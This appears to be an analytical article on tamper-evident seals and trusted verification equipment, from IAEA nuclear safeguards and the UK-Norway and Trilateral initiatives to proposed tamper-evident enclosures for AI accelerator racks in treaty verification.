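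The prototype's code has two letters, each drawn from a set of 13, so an intruder has a 1 in 169 chance of guessing it. A four-byte code would cut the chance to 1 in 4.3 billion. Headquarters can also use the code to catch inspectors who skip the check. If it doesn't tell them the code in advance, they can report it correctly only by opening the container and reading the display. And since a sensor inside can monitor the whole volume, the seal may detect a hole cut in the back wall as well as an opened door, whereas a loop on the hasp could not detect the hole.

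Anti-evidence seals have limits. A failed battery looks the same as an attack, which Johnston and colleagues say is true of any electronic seal. The seal must also erase its secret before an intruder can read it, so the design depends on its sensors. The team had made more than 20 kinds of anti-evidence seal by 2006, but they say none of the five electronic prototypes they describe was fully developed, and they call their own ratings of the seals' security speculation. The team that invented these seals had also found all the conventional ones inadequate, so a separate team would have to attack the new seals before anyone could say how much better they are.

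The EOSS already applies the same principle to its housing, with its cryptographic keys as the secret, but it records openings of its fibre loop more conventionally, in a log.

### How far the results apply to IAEA seals

The Los Alamos tests took place in a laboratory, and Johnston and Garcia acknowledge that the conditions favoured the attackers in some ways and the defenders in others. The attackers benefited because sponsors rarely paid for blind tests, in which inspectors examine a mixture of attacked and untouched seals without knowing which is which. Sponsors were usually content to watch a demonstration or look at an attacked seal, so the claim that an inspector would have missed a particular attack may rest on the judgement of those present. When tests did involve inspectors, the defenders benefited because managers often sent their best ones, who knew that a test was under way and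 were unusually alert. Johnston and Garcia do not say which effect was larger.

Testing seals undisturbed at a workbench is realistic for treaty inspections, because the host owns the building. Johnston and Garcia wanted dozens or even hundreds of sample seals for a good assessment, and thought an adversary could get them because most manufacturers give them away. That is less realistic for treaty inspections, because a host cannot order E-CAP seals with the IAEA's marks inside, although a state could buy or build similar seals to practise on.

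The sample was also not random, because the team studied the seals that its sponsors and its own interests brought to it. It defeated all 244 types it studied, about 5 per cent of the more than 5,000 that Johnston estimates exist. If the sample had been random, this result would imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that no more than about 1.2 per cent of all designs would have resisted the same team, but here that figure is only a rough guide. The average defeat times depend heavily on the mix of seals, since adhesive tapes made up 30 per cent of the first 94 designs. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) says that no commercial loop seal meets the IAEA's requirements, so results for commercial products may not apply to the Agency's own seals. The most direct evidence on nuclear seals comes from *Nuclear safeguards and security* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2005),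 which reports quick, low-tech defeats of at least 20 seals then in nuclear use somewhere in the world.

In its 1997 announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory stressed that defeating a seal does not mean defeating the whole security programme, since a warehouse also has fences, guards and alarms. This argument is weaker for international inspections, because the fences and guards belong to the party under suspicion. Johnston and colleagues call this a backwards security problem, in which the adversary owns the site, has a state's resources and can keep inspectors out much of the time. The inspectorate can count only the layers it controls as protection, such as its cameras, a second seal of a different kind and fresh measurements of the material.

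Several of the designs have also changed since 2006. The IAEA introduced the FVPS and the AUAS, its newest electronic seal, after the Los Alamos counts ended, so those results do not cover them. The E-CAP, however, was in use throughout the Los Alamos programme and remains in service, and states have had nearly 60 years to study it. White and colleagues argue that long service is itself a weakness because it gives an adversary more time to exploit any flaw they find. Smartt's *Puck and Puck/SAW Loop Seals (Final Report)* likewise recommends replacing seal types periodically.

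### Tests of heat, handling and age

Laboratories also test whether seals survive ordinary use, and people sometimes mistake these tests for evidence of security. A seal may tolerate frost, heat and rough handling and still be easy to defeat. Johnston treats strength and durability tests as useful but separate from a vulnerability assessment.

For a store of fissile material at Mayak in Russia, environmental testing of candidate seals was separate from the assessment of their vulnerability. PNNL did the environmental tests, on seals that included the COBRA seal, a tamper-evident tape and a metal cup seal with the IAEA's scratched marks. These tests could be used to check, for example, whether a tape would still stick after a winter, but not whether someone could lift it and put it back. Los Alamos assessed vulnerability in parallel, and PNNL left those results out of its report. All the environmental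 tests took place in the United States, and the Russian organisations responsible for the store would have had to accept the results before anyone could use the seals there.

Environmental tests can still reveal a serious security problem, because inspectors soon learn to ignore a seal that raises false alarms. White and colleagues found false alarms with their puck-shaped seal, which turns dark when air gets in. Of the 83 pucks they assembled for testing, one changed colour without any tampering and four more did so when the researchers inserted the wire, a failure rate of 6 per cent before the tests had begun. The pucks then survived drops from three metres and a crushing force of 350 pounds. But at 55 °C and above they darkened noticeably within four days, whereas the IAEA had asked for a seal that could withstand up to 150 °C.

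Pucks also darkened at room temperature. After three or four months, some were dark enough for an inspector to suspect tampering. The team traced the fault to the rubbery plugs that let the wire through, since only pucks without plugs did not darken. A loop seal needs a wire, so the researchers could not leave the plugs out. The aged pucks still turned black within an hour or two of drilling. This shows that the chemistry still worked, but the test did not involve anyone trying to avoid detection.

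### The IAEA's own assessments

Brockman, Johnston and colleagues (2010) explain in *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* that a seal must pass a vulnerability assessment, which tests whether it can be defeated, before the IAEA deploys it. National laboratories can supply the assessors, as Sandia did for the EOSS in the late 1990s. A bad result at the end of development can waste years of work or force developers to abandon the seal. In 1998 the General Physics Institute in Moscow suggested pairing the assessors with the designers from the start. This approach costs more and takes longer, but it produced the IAEA's VOID-3, an improved adhesive label seal.

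Designers are more likely to listen to assessors who work with them as colleagues from early on than to critics who arrive after the moulds are made. But early involvement also makes the assessors less independent, because they are judging a design they helped shape. Having a second team attack the finished seal would solve this problem, but would cost more.

Johnston would also object to the idea that a seal can pass an assessment. Assessors never know whether they have found the best attack, and they run out of time and money before they can try every possibility. He regards an assessment that finds no weaknesses as worthless. The IAEA still has to decide whether to deploy a seal, and it can reasonably use an assessment to reject a bad one. A favorable result means that a particular team, with a particular budget, found nothing that the Agency considered disqualifying.

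Outsiders cannot tell how demanding that test is. The IAEA's public accounts of its seals leave out which attacks the assessors tried, how long they had and how often an inspector detected the tampering. The Los Alamos team also withheld its methods, because they would help a thief. Assessors could publish some of this information without much risk. Johnston recommends a non-sensitive statistical summary, and he and Garcia want every assessment report to include who did the work, what conflicts of interest they had and how much time and money each attack took. The 244-design study shows that assessors can publish such figures without explaining how to beat any seal.

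A device assessment may also miss weaknesses in the organisation that uses the device. In 2005 Johnston and colleagues criticised the IAEA for doing little or no background checking on its employees, including those who process inspection data. Someone with access to the archive of reference photographs might help a counterfeit seal pass inspection without any skill at making seals.

Neither the Los Alamos papers nor the IAEA's public accounts of its seals describe a covert defeat of an IAEA seal in the field. The breaches in North Korea were open. The lack of reported covert defeats is only weak evidence that the seals have worked, because inspectors cannot report a defeat they did not detect. If hosts had secretly opened 50 of the 17,000 passive seals that the IAEA checked in 2021, and inspectors had missed them all, the public record would be the same. If clumsy attempts were common, they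 should have come to light by now, although the Agency might have kept them confidential or recorded them as unexplained damage. Its random remeasurements are a more direct check, but they would not expose an intruder who opened an equipment cabinet, altered something inside and took nothing.

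## Making one device credible to two distrustful states

In ordinary safeguards, the IAEA chooses its own seals and cameras, and the state under inspection has mostly commercial secrets to protect. At a nuclear weapons site, or in a data centre that holds an unreleased AI model, the host has as much reason to distrust the device as the inspector. The inspector fears that the host has altered the device so that it never reports a violation, while the host fears that it contains a hidden transmitter or that its normal reports reveal more than the two sides agreed to.

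In disarmament talks early in the Cold War, the United States thought a promise to disarm was empty without adequate control, while the Soviet Union thought inspection without disarmament amounted to espionage, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Negotiators still have to balance these concerns. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, describes a workshop meant to help states weigh confidence in verification against intrusiveness and the risk to classified information.

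### Who had the device last

*Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001) sets out the views of a task force of American weapons laboratories and government agencies. It defines authentication as the process by which the inspector gains appropriate confidence that a monitoring system reports the true state of an item. Certification is the process by which the host assures itself that the system will not reveal classified information, and it includes every other check the host requires before the system may run on its site. The IAEA applies "authentication" to data rather than equipment. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* calls both sides' checks "equipment authentication", which requires host and inspector to approve the same device.

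The two processes interfere with each other. Suppose the inspector builds a radiation detector and brings it to a warhead store, and the host takes it away for a month to look for transmitters. When the detector comes back, the inspector can't be sure that its insides are unchanged, and wants a month alone with it too. The host then has to examine it again. Each private examination undoes the assurance the other side gained from its own, so confidence in the device depends mostly on who had it last.

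At a weapons site, the host is nearly always the last party to be alone with the device. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007), a set of Sandia slides, specifies that once the host has certified the equipment, only trusted personnel may be alone with it. After the detector has measured a real warhead, its memory may contain secrets, so the inspector can't take it home. The inspector must therefore gain confidence in the device before the host's last turn alone with it, or by methods that don't require being alone with it.

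Testing the device in front of both parties helps, but it does not protect against what Tolk calls a hidden switch, a feature that lets the host make the detector work properly during tests and give false results in use. A radio signal or a particular date might trigger it. Kouzes and colleagues want the housing to block signals in both directions, to prevent remote commands as well as leaks of secret information.

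They also want engineers to plan for authentication from the first design. An old, simple processor may be better than a fast one with many unneeded features, because every extra feature is another place to hide something. The system should have little or no operating system, and engineers should disable any hardware it doesn't use. Even so, the cost of authentication rises ever faster as the inspector demands more confidence, and no amount of money brings certainty. Every repair or upgrade means authenticating the device again.

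### Simmons's problem

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, worked on a narrower version of this conflict. His *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) assumes that the measuring system is sound and that cheating can occur only in the data, through forgery, alteration or the replay of old messages. The host and the inspector each assume the other will cheat.

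To verify a treaty that bans underground nuclear tests, an inspector might bury a seismometer in the host state's territory and receive its readings over the host's lines. If the readings are unprotected, the host can replace the record of a test with an hour of data from when the ground was quiet.

The seismometer could encrypt all its data with a key shared only with the inspector. This would stop the host from forging readings, but the host would have good reason to refuse. Because it couldn't read the data, it couldn't rule out that the instrument was also reporting the movements of heavy vehicles at a nearby base.

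A better arrangement is to send the readings in plain form, each followed by a short authentication code like the EOSS seal's, which the seismometer calculates with the secret key. The host can then read the data, but it can't check the code, which could contain anything. The inspector, who holds the key, can also forge codes and could invent the record of a nuclear test that never happened. Giving the host the key would let it check the codes, but also forge them. Either way, a third country asked to judge a dispute could not tell which of them was lying.

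The inspector might give the host each key after the seismometer has stopped using it. The host could then confirm, some weeks late, that the old codes contained nothing extra. But once the host has a key, both sides could forge the records made with it, so those records would no longer persuade anyone else.

Public-key signatures solve most of this, because the host can read and check every message before it leaves the country but can't forge one. The remaining problem is that someone else may know the private key. Sandia's item monitors generate their private keys inside the housing, but a state that did not build the monitor has only the builder's word that the key is unpredictable and that no copy exists.

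Simmons's solution is to chain two or more authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it supplied. In a simple version, the host and the inspector each contribute a signing module, and a reading counts only if it has valid signatures from both. Neither can forge the other's signature, so a forgery would require all the parties to conspire. None of the data has to be secret. If the host later published its own key and called the records fakes, the inspector could still rely on the signature from its own module. A third country might suspect the inspector of using the published key to forge records, so it would benefit from contributing a module too.

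Signatures can also conceal messages. In many signature schemes, a single reading has a huge number of valid signatures, because the device mixes in a fresh random number each time. A device built to leak data could keep signing the same reading until a signature ended in the eight bits it was meant to send, which would take about 256 attempts on average. The signature would still pass the host's check. At one reading a minute, the device could leak a 256-bit secret key in 32 minutes. Simmons called such a hidden path a subliminal channel.

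A signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message prevents a device from hiding information in its choice of signature. The device can still hide information in the timing of its messages or in the last digits of its readings, where it looks like noise. The two sides can agree to round the readings before the device signs them and to release messages at fixed times. These rules reduce how much a dishonest device could secretly send, but it is hard to prove that they eliminate every hidden channel.

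### Choosing devices at random

Random selection avoids the contest over who examines the device last, because nobody has to examine the unit that goes into service. The host builds a batch of identical units, and the inspector picks some to take home and cut apart and another for use. The host doesn't know in advance which units will be cut apart and which will be used.

Suppose the host builds ten units, and the inspector randomly picks three for laboratory testing and one of the other seven for service. If the host has rigged all ten, the laboratory will find out. If it has rigged one, that unit has only a 10 per cent chance of entering service. The host does best by rigging two, which gives it a 13 per cent chance of getting a rigged unit into service undetected and a 53 per cent chance of getting caught. These odds hold only if the laboratory can recognise a rigged unit. Tolk suggests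 checking each sample by eye, X-ray and microscope against a "golden copy" from a trusted source.

If the inspector supplies the batch, the host can likewise take a random sample and search it for transmitters. Either way, the unexamined units must stay in joint custody until both sides install them. Each side can put its own seal on the crate, so that neither can open it without the other finding out. Kouzes and colleagues extend these precautions to spare parts and to the radioactive sources that inspectors use for calibration, since a host that could swap the calibration source could make an untampered detector give false readings.

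Tolk also recommends "blind buys", in which the inspector purchases parts anonymously so that the seller doesn't know which customer to cheat. The purchases should include the compiler (the program that turns readable source code into machine code) and, if possible, enough processors at the start to last the whole agreement.

Neither method helps with a weakness in the design, because every unit in the batch, including the golden copy, would have it and they would all match. Random selection has to come before the first secret measurement, because afterwards the host can't let a unit leave. From then on, the inspector depends on seals and enclosures, which Tolk says must be the best available for any equipment that inspectors cannot authenticate after use.

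### Answers without measurements

An information barrier takes a secret measurement and releases only an answer that the two sides agreed on in advance, usually yes or no. The inspector never sees the data but may know exactly how the system processes them. Kouzes and colleagues describe two kinds. An attribute system tests a physical quantity against a threshold, for example to check whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes is high enough for weapons. A template system reports whether the item matches a reference item of known identity. The template system needs less physics, but somebody first has to establish that the reference item is genuine.

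An instrument that answers only yes or no can still reveal a lot. Tolk notes that a short counting time would indicate a strong radiation source, so the instrument should spend the same time on every item. The threshold must also stay fixed, because an inspector who could change it between measurements could halve the range of possible values with each answer. Ten answers would narrow the range by a factor of about a thousand.

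### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began to study how the Agency could verify plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons. Shea, who ran the IAEA's side of the project, explains in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that waiting for the two states to convert the material into forms that revealed nothing about warhead design might have delayed verification by decades. The parties therefore looked for a way to verify the material while it was still in secret forms, including intact warhead components.

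They considered every measurement method, starting with those the IAEA used in ordinary safeguards, and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They settled on attribute tests behind an information barrier. The plutonium tests checked whether the item contained plutonium, whether its isotopic composition was right, and whether there was enough of it. The system combined a neutron counter with a gamma-ray spectrometer inside an enclosure, and a "security watchdog" shut it down if anyone opened an access point. The IAEA was also to have reference samples that would pass and fail each test, so that inspectors could see the system produce both results.

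The host's fears largely determined where the equipment came from. Every instrument had to be made in the country that would use it and certified by that country's security officials. The IAEA therefore could not use its normal authentication methods, and Shea called authentication its most challenging task. The problem was still unresolved when Shea looked back on the project at a seminar years later (VCDNP, *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, 2014).

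The project stopped in 2002 for political reasons. New administrations in both countries decided, as Shea put it, to "call it a success, and walk away". They left it to each state to negotiate an agreement with the IAEA, and neither did. Scientists continued the technical work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, argue that states could still use the project's model agreement. The Trilateral Initiative established that a host's secrets can be protected on paper and in a prototype, but not how an inspector could trust an instrument that the host had built, certified and maintained.

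### The UK-Norway Initiative

Britain and Norway took up this second problem in 2007, in the first such collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. They designed an information barrier together, and each country then built one. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a germanium detector connected to a box of ordinary commercial electronics. A green light meant the container held the declared material, and a red light meant it held none or too little. The box then deleted its data. Because the inspector would see only a light, the two countries considered joint design essential.

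The electronics consisted of separate modules. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to replace any module and then examine the one removed. Afterwards, the inspector could examine every module except the data processor, which had handled the secret measurement. That exception is a problem for the inspector because a host would most want to cheat in the data processor.

In June 2009 Britain and Norway tested the barrier in a mock dismantlement in Norway. To avoid spreading weapon secrets, they swapped roles, with Norway playing a nuclear power and Britain a state without nuclear weapons, and used cobalt-60 in place of plutonium. The host supplied all the equipment in the secure area. Its staff did the measuring and sealing while the inspectors watched, and the two sides held the data jointly until the host released them. Both prototypes worked, but the teams only pretended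 to have authenticated the host's equipment beforehand, so the exercise did not test authentication, the weakest point of the procedure.

The inspectors also had trouble with seals. The Norwegian scientist Høibråten (2011) reports in *NWS and NNWS*, an account of the lessons, that some types were unsuitable for particular surfaces and vehicles. The teams relied on seals only for short periods, and new ideas were needed for longer ones. Høibråten also points to the "initialisation problem". A good chain of custody shows that the item at the end is the one that came in, but not that it was a real warhead to begin with.

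A second exercise, at a British weapons site in December 2010, had more realistic security. The host refused to discuss how the containers were built, so the inspectors could not judge how well the seals or the radiation detector would work on them. They also knew too little about the building to be sure that the host could not fake a measurement. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that they left with an incomplete picture of the site. Inspectors could face the same serious problems in sealing any box whose construction the host regards as secret.

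In 2012 the team continued its work on the barrier by measuring plutonium samples of some hundreds of grams at Dounreay in Scotland, and then improved the analysis. It also wrote the software in both Ada and assembly code to find out which was easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy to read but needs a compiler, which is another program to trust. Assembly code corresponds closely to the processor's own instructions but takes longer to read. The team had not announced an answer by 2015. It described the barrier as a research tool that would be hard to use in a real inspection.

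Britain and Norway distinguish trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence. Friendly hosts make inspections easier, but inspectors may mistake their trust in the host for confidence in the process. Britain and Norway are allies, as are Britain and the United States, which together tested verification methods on real warheads between 2000 and 2015. NNSA, the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons, reported that those tests indicated warhead monitoring is technically feasible (NNSA, 2017). But the British and American governments could already legally exchange classified information, so an instrument that leaked it would have done little harm. Neither programme shows that two rivals would accept the same equipment.

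### Shared equipment and seals that operators handle

The IAEA already shares some devices, known as joint-use equipment, with a second party such as a plant's operator or Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate. In countries where both inspectorates work, their agreements require them to coordinate to avoid duplicating effort. Richter mentions that both adopted the VACOSS electronic seal after 1990.

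Two inspectorates that share a device want the same thing from it, but an operator may not. If the operator's computer received a detector's readings first and forwarded them to the IAEA, the operator could change them on the way. The remedy is to sign the readings at the source, as is done with the IAEA's cameras, and then send each party its own copy. The operator then gets the data it needs to run the plant, but it also learns exactly what the IAEA knows, which reassures an honest operator but also helps a dishonest one.

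*Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* explains that under current practice, operators may apply IAEA seals or remove them, but not both. This keeps an inspector involved in either the sealing or the removal. An operator who did both could take something out of a cask before sealing it, or break the seal in transit, replace it and report no problems.

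The rule would be expensive at Sweden's planned repository for spent fuel, because staff would seal casks at one site and unseal them at another, and at least one of the two would need an inspector all the time. Sandia has therefore studied what it would take for an operator to apply, verify and remove a seal with the IAEA's approval. The seals are especially important because nobody can measure a canister again once it is underground.

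To replace the inspector, such a seal would need to record when it closed and opened, sign the record with a key the operator can't reach, and send it to the IAEA before the canister goes down. Even then, an operator might close the loop around nothing, or around the wrong cask, and the record would still correctly show that the seal had stayed shut. A camera at each end could cover that gap, so the operator wouldn't need an inspector present but would still be under surveillance.

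### A standing inspectorate or two rivals

Nuclear agreements have been verified by a permanent third party, the IAEA, and by mutual inspection between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares the records of the two approaches. Neither has had a known major failure in its strongest form, but there have been at most a few known attempts at serious violations, so the evidence is limited. Weaker versions did fail. The IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

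Rivals have strong reasons to inspect carefully, because each would suffer if the other cheated. They also have satellites and spies to tell them where to inspect, whereas the IAEA has to wait for governments to volunteer such information. Rivals also take turns as host and inspector. A rule that gives the host the last private access to equipment helps a state when it hosts but hurts it when it inspects, so both have reason to agree on a fair rule. This symmetry breaks down when one side has much more to hide, as the leader in a technology usually does.

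Other countries give a rival's accusation less weight than an IAEA finding, because they may suspect the rival of lying for advantage. The IAEA also keeps its archives, trained staff and standard procedures when governments change. But its staff come from many countries, including states without nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers to help such states acquire them. An instrument that leaked a warhead's design to an IAEA inspector would therefore do more damage than one that leaked it to a rival who already knew how to build warheads. For AI, a leak to the rival may do more damage, because the rival is the one party that could use a stolen training method immediately. That would favour a third party as inspector, if both sides could agree on one.

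The choices can be combined. Each rival could keep its own signing module and the right to pick samples, while a standing body stored the records and ran the laboratory. That body could also add a module and act as the arbiter in Simmons's scheme.

### Does publishing the design help the attacker?

Tolk argues that all source code in treaty equipment must be open to inspection and all design features documented. If parts of a device were secret, the host couldn't certify it and the inspector couldn't authenticate it. Both states therefore have to see the whole design. The inspector gives up less by this than it might seem, because a host with the resources of a state and months with the device on its own territory will probably learn how it works anyway.

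It is less clear whether everyone else should see the design too. The case for publication is weaker for seals than for ciphers. A sound cipher stays secure when an attacker knows everything but the key, and outside experts find mistakes that the designers missed. The hidden scratches in an E-CAP act rather like a key, but much of a physical seal's strength depends on the attacker not having thought of the right trick, and a published drawing gives many more people a chance to think of it. A host state has already had that chance, so publication changes little between the two treaty partners. It mostly helps outsiders, who may report the flaws they find or exploit them.

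Openness doesn't rule out sabotage either. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, whose specifications anyone could read. They propose that the designers justify every choice to the other side in detail, because a planted weakness is likely to have no good justification.

It seems best to show both states the complete design, publish the software and chip logic, and share attacks on the physical parts only with the two governments and their testers. The private keys should stay inside the devices, and nobody should know beforehand which units the inspector will pick. Tolk wants every party to do its own vulnerability assessment. A host that found a flaw might keep quiet and exploit it. But if its rival used the same seal, keeping quiet would let the rival exploit the flaw too, which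 gives both some reason to report it.

### A jointly trusted enclosure for AI accelerators

Aarne and Petrie think software, firmware and the guarantee processor's logic could come from existing designs, including open-source security projects such as OpenTitan, because experts can check logic once it has been designed. They are warier about the secure enclosure because physical protection is a less established science and harder to prove correct, so they suggest that the states may have to design the enclosure together from scratch. Britain and Norway's experience supports this, but also suggests that joint design between friendly states takes years.

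For states that can't work together, Aarne and Petrie propose redundancy. Each bloc would build its own guarantee processor to the same specification, every output would pass through both, and the device would lock if their results differed. As in Simmons's chain, each side would need to trust only its own part. To protect the circuit that compares the results, they suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. In their illustration, the extra hardware might raise the cost of security from 5 per cent of the accelerator's cost to 10 per cent. Nested enclosures would also make the accelerator harder to cool and repair.

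Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's accelerators, since it would have good reason to make them strong. Aarne and Petrie would not do this with the guarantee processor, because a bloc that built its rival's processors might be able to shut them down.

Concern about who last had the device would extend back to the chip factory. Aarne and Petrie want representatives of the main blocs on site, cameras, tamper-evident packaging between factories, and random routing of processors to independent testing centres. Customers would also receive a random mix of devices, so that nobody who had corrupted a batch could arrange to buy it. Once an accelerator had run a secret model, the host would probably object to its removal for examination, just as Britain and Norway excluded their data processor, so destructive tests would have to take place mainly before delivery.

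One proposal is to test about one finished device in a thousand and image some of those in detail. If 1,000 devices had been altered, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. The chance would fall to about 10 per cent for 100 altered devices and 0.1 per cent for a single one. Sampling at that rate could expose an attempt to corrupt a whole training cluster, but if a state needed only one altered accelerator to copy out a model, the tests would almost certainly miss it.

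## How sealing an AI accelerator differs from sealing a nuclear container

A sealed drum of uranium needs no electricity, cooling or cables between inspections, and its owner rarely has a good reason to open it. An AI accelerator is useful only while it runs, so its enclosure needs gaps to let in power, data and coolant and to let out heat and results. Someone also has to open the enclosure when a part fails, which gives the host an excuse to break a seal.

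### Heat, cables and repairs

New accelerators give off much more heat than those available when Petrie and Aarne published their enclosure proposal in April 2025. They allowed for up to 1,200 watts per chip, the figure for the B200 from Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives 2,300 watts for Nvidia's newer Rubin chip, up from an earlier 1,800, so at full load each one gives off about as much heat as a domestic kettle.

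Nvidia packs 72 of these chips and 36 ordinary processors into a rack called the Vera Rubin NVL72. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown* puts the rack's power draw at about 190 or 230 kilowatts, depending on the power setting. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a guide from Supermicro, which builds the racks, allows for 227 kilowatts of cooling. Removing that much heat would take about 5.4 litres of water per second if the water warmed by 10 °C. A cask of spent nuclear fuel also gives off heat, but that heat can escape through the cask's closed wall.

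An air-cooled machine needs vents, which may be wide enough to admit a probe. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the vents with metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path to the inside, and using radio waves to check that nobody has changed the foam's shape. Liquid cooling needs smaller openings. Parker (2026), in *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, reports that a Rubin system has no fans and that liquid cools every component. The enclosure could keep its own coolant in a closed loop and transfer heat to the host's water at the wall, so that no pipe would run from the outside to the chips.

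The coolant may cause false alarms. It can enter a Rubin system at up to 45 °C, and if it warmed by 10 °C it would leave at 55 °C. Sandia's brown-staining pucks gave false alarms at that temperature, so an enclosure based on them would need insulation from the pipes or a different chemistry.

Unlike a drum, an AI accelerator needs data cables. The host needs these connections to use the hardware, but can also send new software and commands through them, changing what happens inside the box without touching its wall. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* lists the connections of one compute tray, the flat drawer that holds some of a rack's processors. They carry 14.4 terabytes a second over NVLink, Nvidia's link between accelerators, and another 1.6 terabits a second of network traffic for each accelerator.

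Repairs would routinely break the seals on AI accelerators. A rack contains about 1.3 million components, according to Hashrate Index, and a technician can swap a tray in about five minutes. Nvidia specifies about 40,000 Rubin chips for a 100-megawatt site. If a hypothetical 5 per cent of them needed repair each year, staff would have to open enclosures about 2,000 times a year, or more than five times a day. A host could disguise tampering as one of these repairs, and inspectors might not be able to resolve their doubts by remeasuring the contents, as they would with a drum of nuclear material. Petrie and Aarne therefore want rules for maintenance access that prevent this.

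### Where to put the wall

Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures ranging from a single chip to a whole data centre. The table below applies their options to the Rubin racks that Supermicro began shipping in September 2026. Each rack has 18 compute trays with four accelerators each, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026). The surface areas are based on an assumed tray size of 80 by 44 by 4.4 centimetres and an assumed rack size of 2.2 by 1.2 by 0.6 metres.

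| Boundary | Accelerators exposed by one breach | What crosses the wall | Surface to inspect | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | Heat, through a very thin layer; power; all data links | A few square centimetres, hidden under the cooling plate | Replace the sealed chip, probably with its board |
| Board | 2 | Coolant or heat, power, NVLink, network | Small, but inside the tray | Replace the sealed board |
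| Tray | 4 | Coolant pipes, power, NVLink, network | About 0.8 square metres; inspectors must slide the tray out | Swap the sealed tray and repair it elsewhere |
| Rack | 72 | Coolant pipes, power, network | About 9 square metres | Open the rack, or leave failed parts in place |
| Hall | Thousands | Utilities, network and people | Walls, doors and ducts | Staff work inside every day |

A wall around the chip alone has to fit between the chip and the metal plate that cools it, so it must be very thin and conduct heat very well. If 2,300 watts leave through 16 square centimetres of a wall 0.3 millimetres thick, with a conductivity of 1 watt per metre per degree (several times that of most plastics), the chip would have to run about 430 °C hotter than the plate. A copper layer of the same thickness would add only about 1 °C. The wall could be metal, but not the plastic foil that some tamper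 sensors use. But a chip maker could add this enclosure early in the supply chain, and an intruder would probably need a focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale.

Larger enclosures need less wall per accelerator. The 18 trays in a rack have a combined surface of about 15 square metres, while the rack has about 9. But a single flaw in the rack's wall exposes 72 accelerators, rather than the four in a tray.

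Repairs are an even stronger reason to use small enclosures. At a site with 40,000 accelerators and 2,000 repairs a year, opening a tray enclosure for each repair would expose four accelerators at a time, for 8,000 exposures a year. With rack enclosures, each repair would expose 72 accelerators. That makes 144,000 exposures a year, so the average accelerator would be open to tampering three or four times a year.

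The host could instead agree never to open the rack. Petrie and Aarne suggest building in spare accelerators, as makers of solid-state drives do with spare memory. At a failure rate of 5 per cent a year, about 10 of the 72 accelerators would be dead after three years, so one in seven would have to be a spare. At 1 per cent, two spares would be enough. Petrie and Aarne guess that the extra cost would become a significant burden at 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, at 5 per cent if regulations required the enclosure, and at 20 per cent if it had high-level support. A permanently sealed rack would therefore need either very reliable hardware or strong political backing. Spare accelerators also don't help when a shared pump or power supply fails, and they work less well in a grid of chips like Google's, where one dead chip disrupts the routes through it.

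The position of the wall also determines how much data passes between enclosures, where the host could read or alter it. Encryption can protect this data but requires computation. For Nvidia's older H100 chip, Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic with its memory would take computation equal to about 11 per cent of the chip's capacity, compared with about 3 per cent for NVLink traffic and about 0.5 per cent for traffic over PCIe, the slower link towards the wider network. A rack enclosure needs the least encryption because it keeps NVLink inside the wall.

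This advantage may be shrinking. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin rack already encrypts every link among its 72 accelerators and 36 processors. But that encryption may not be enough against a host that opens the hardware. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable states, notes that the threat models of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks. It gives Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, as an example.

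The tray looks like the best unit to seal first. Technicians already replace trays as units, so they could remove a sealed tray and leave it for a joint repair team without breaking the seal in the data hall. A breach of one tray would expose only four accelerators. An enclosure that fits standard tray dimensions would need less redesign than one around each chip. Cameras in the hall could record who removes a tray, and a protected chip inside it would give an intruder a second barrier to get through.

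### The proposed retrofit

Petrie and Aarne outline a research project to make accelerators tamper-evident in existing data centres. They want a "best-effort" design that operators could deploy within one to three years, and estimate that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years. The team would first study the physical security and maintenance needs of AI data centres. It would then survey seals, locks and cameras, including those used by nuclear inspectors, and test the promising ones in realistic conditions. The project would produce specific recommendations, with evidence that the design is secure and does not disrupt the data centre too much. Petrie and Aarne give tamper resistance a lower priority because they expect companies to develop it anyway to protect their models from theft.

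The enclosure is the first of four linked projects, which together might cost $10 million to $100 million. The next project, the guarantee processor, would take 12 to 44 person-years and depends on the enclosure for its physical security, so the estimate of 2 to 10 person-years for the enclosure looks low for anything beyond a first version. That estimate covers adapting known devices, and Petrie and Aarne say the project would "ideally" include an attack by outside testers. Since the Los Alamos team defeated every seal design it studied, the plan should require such an attack and allow time to redesign whatever fails.

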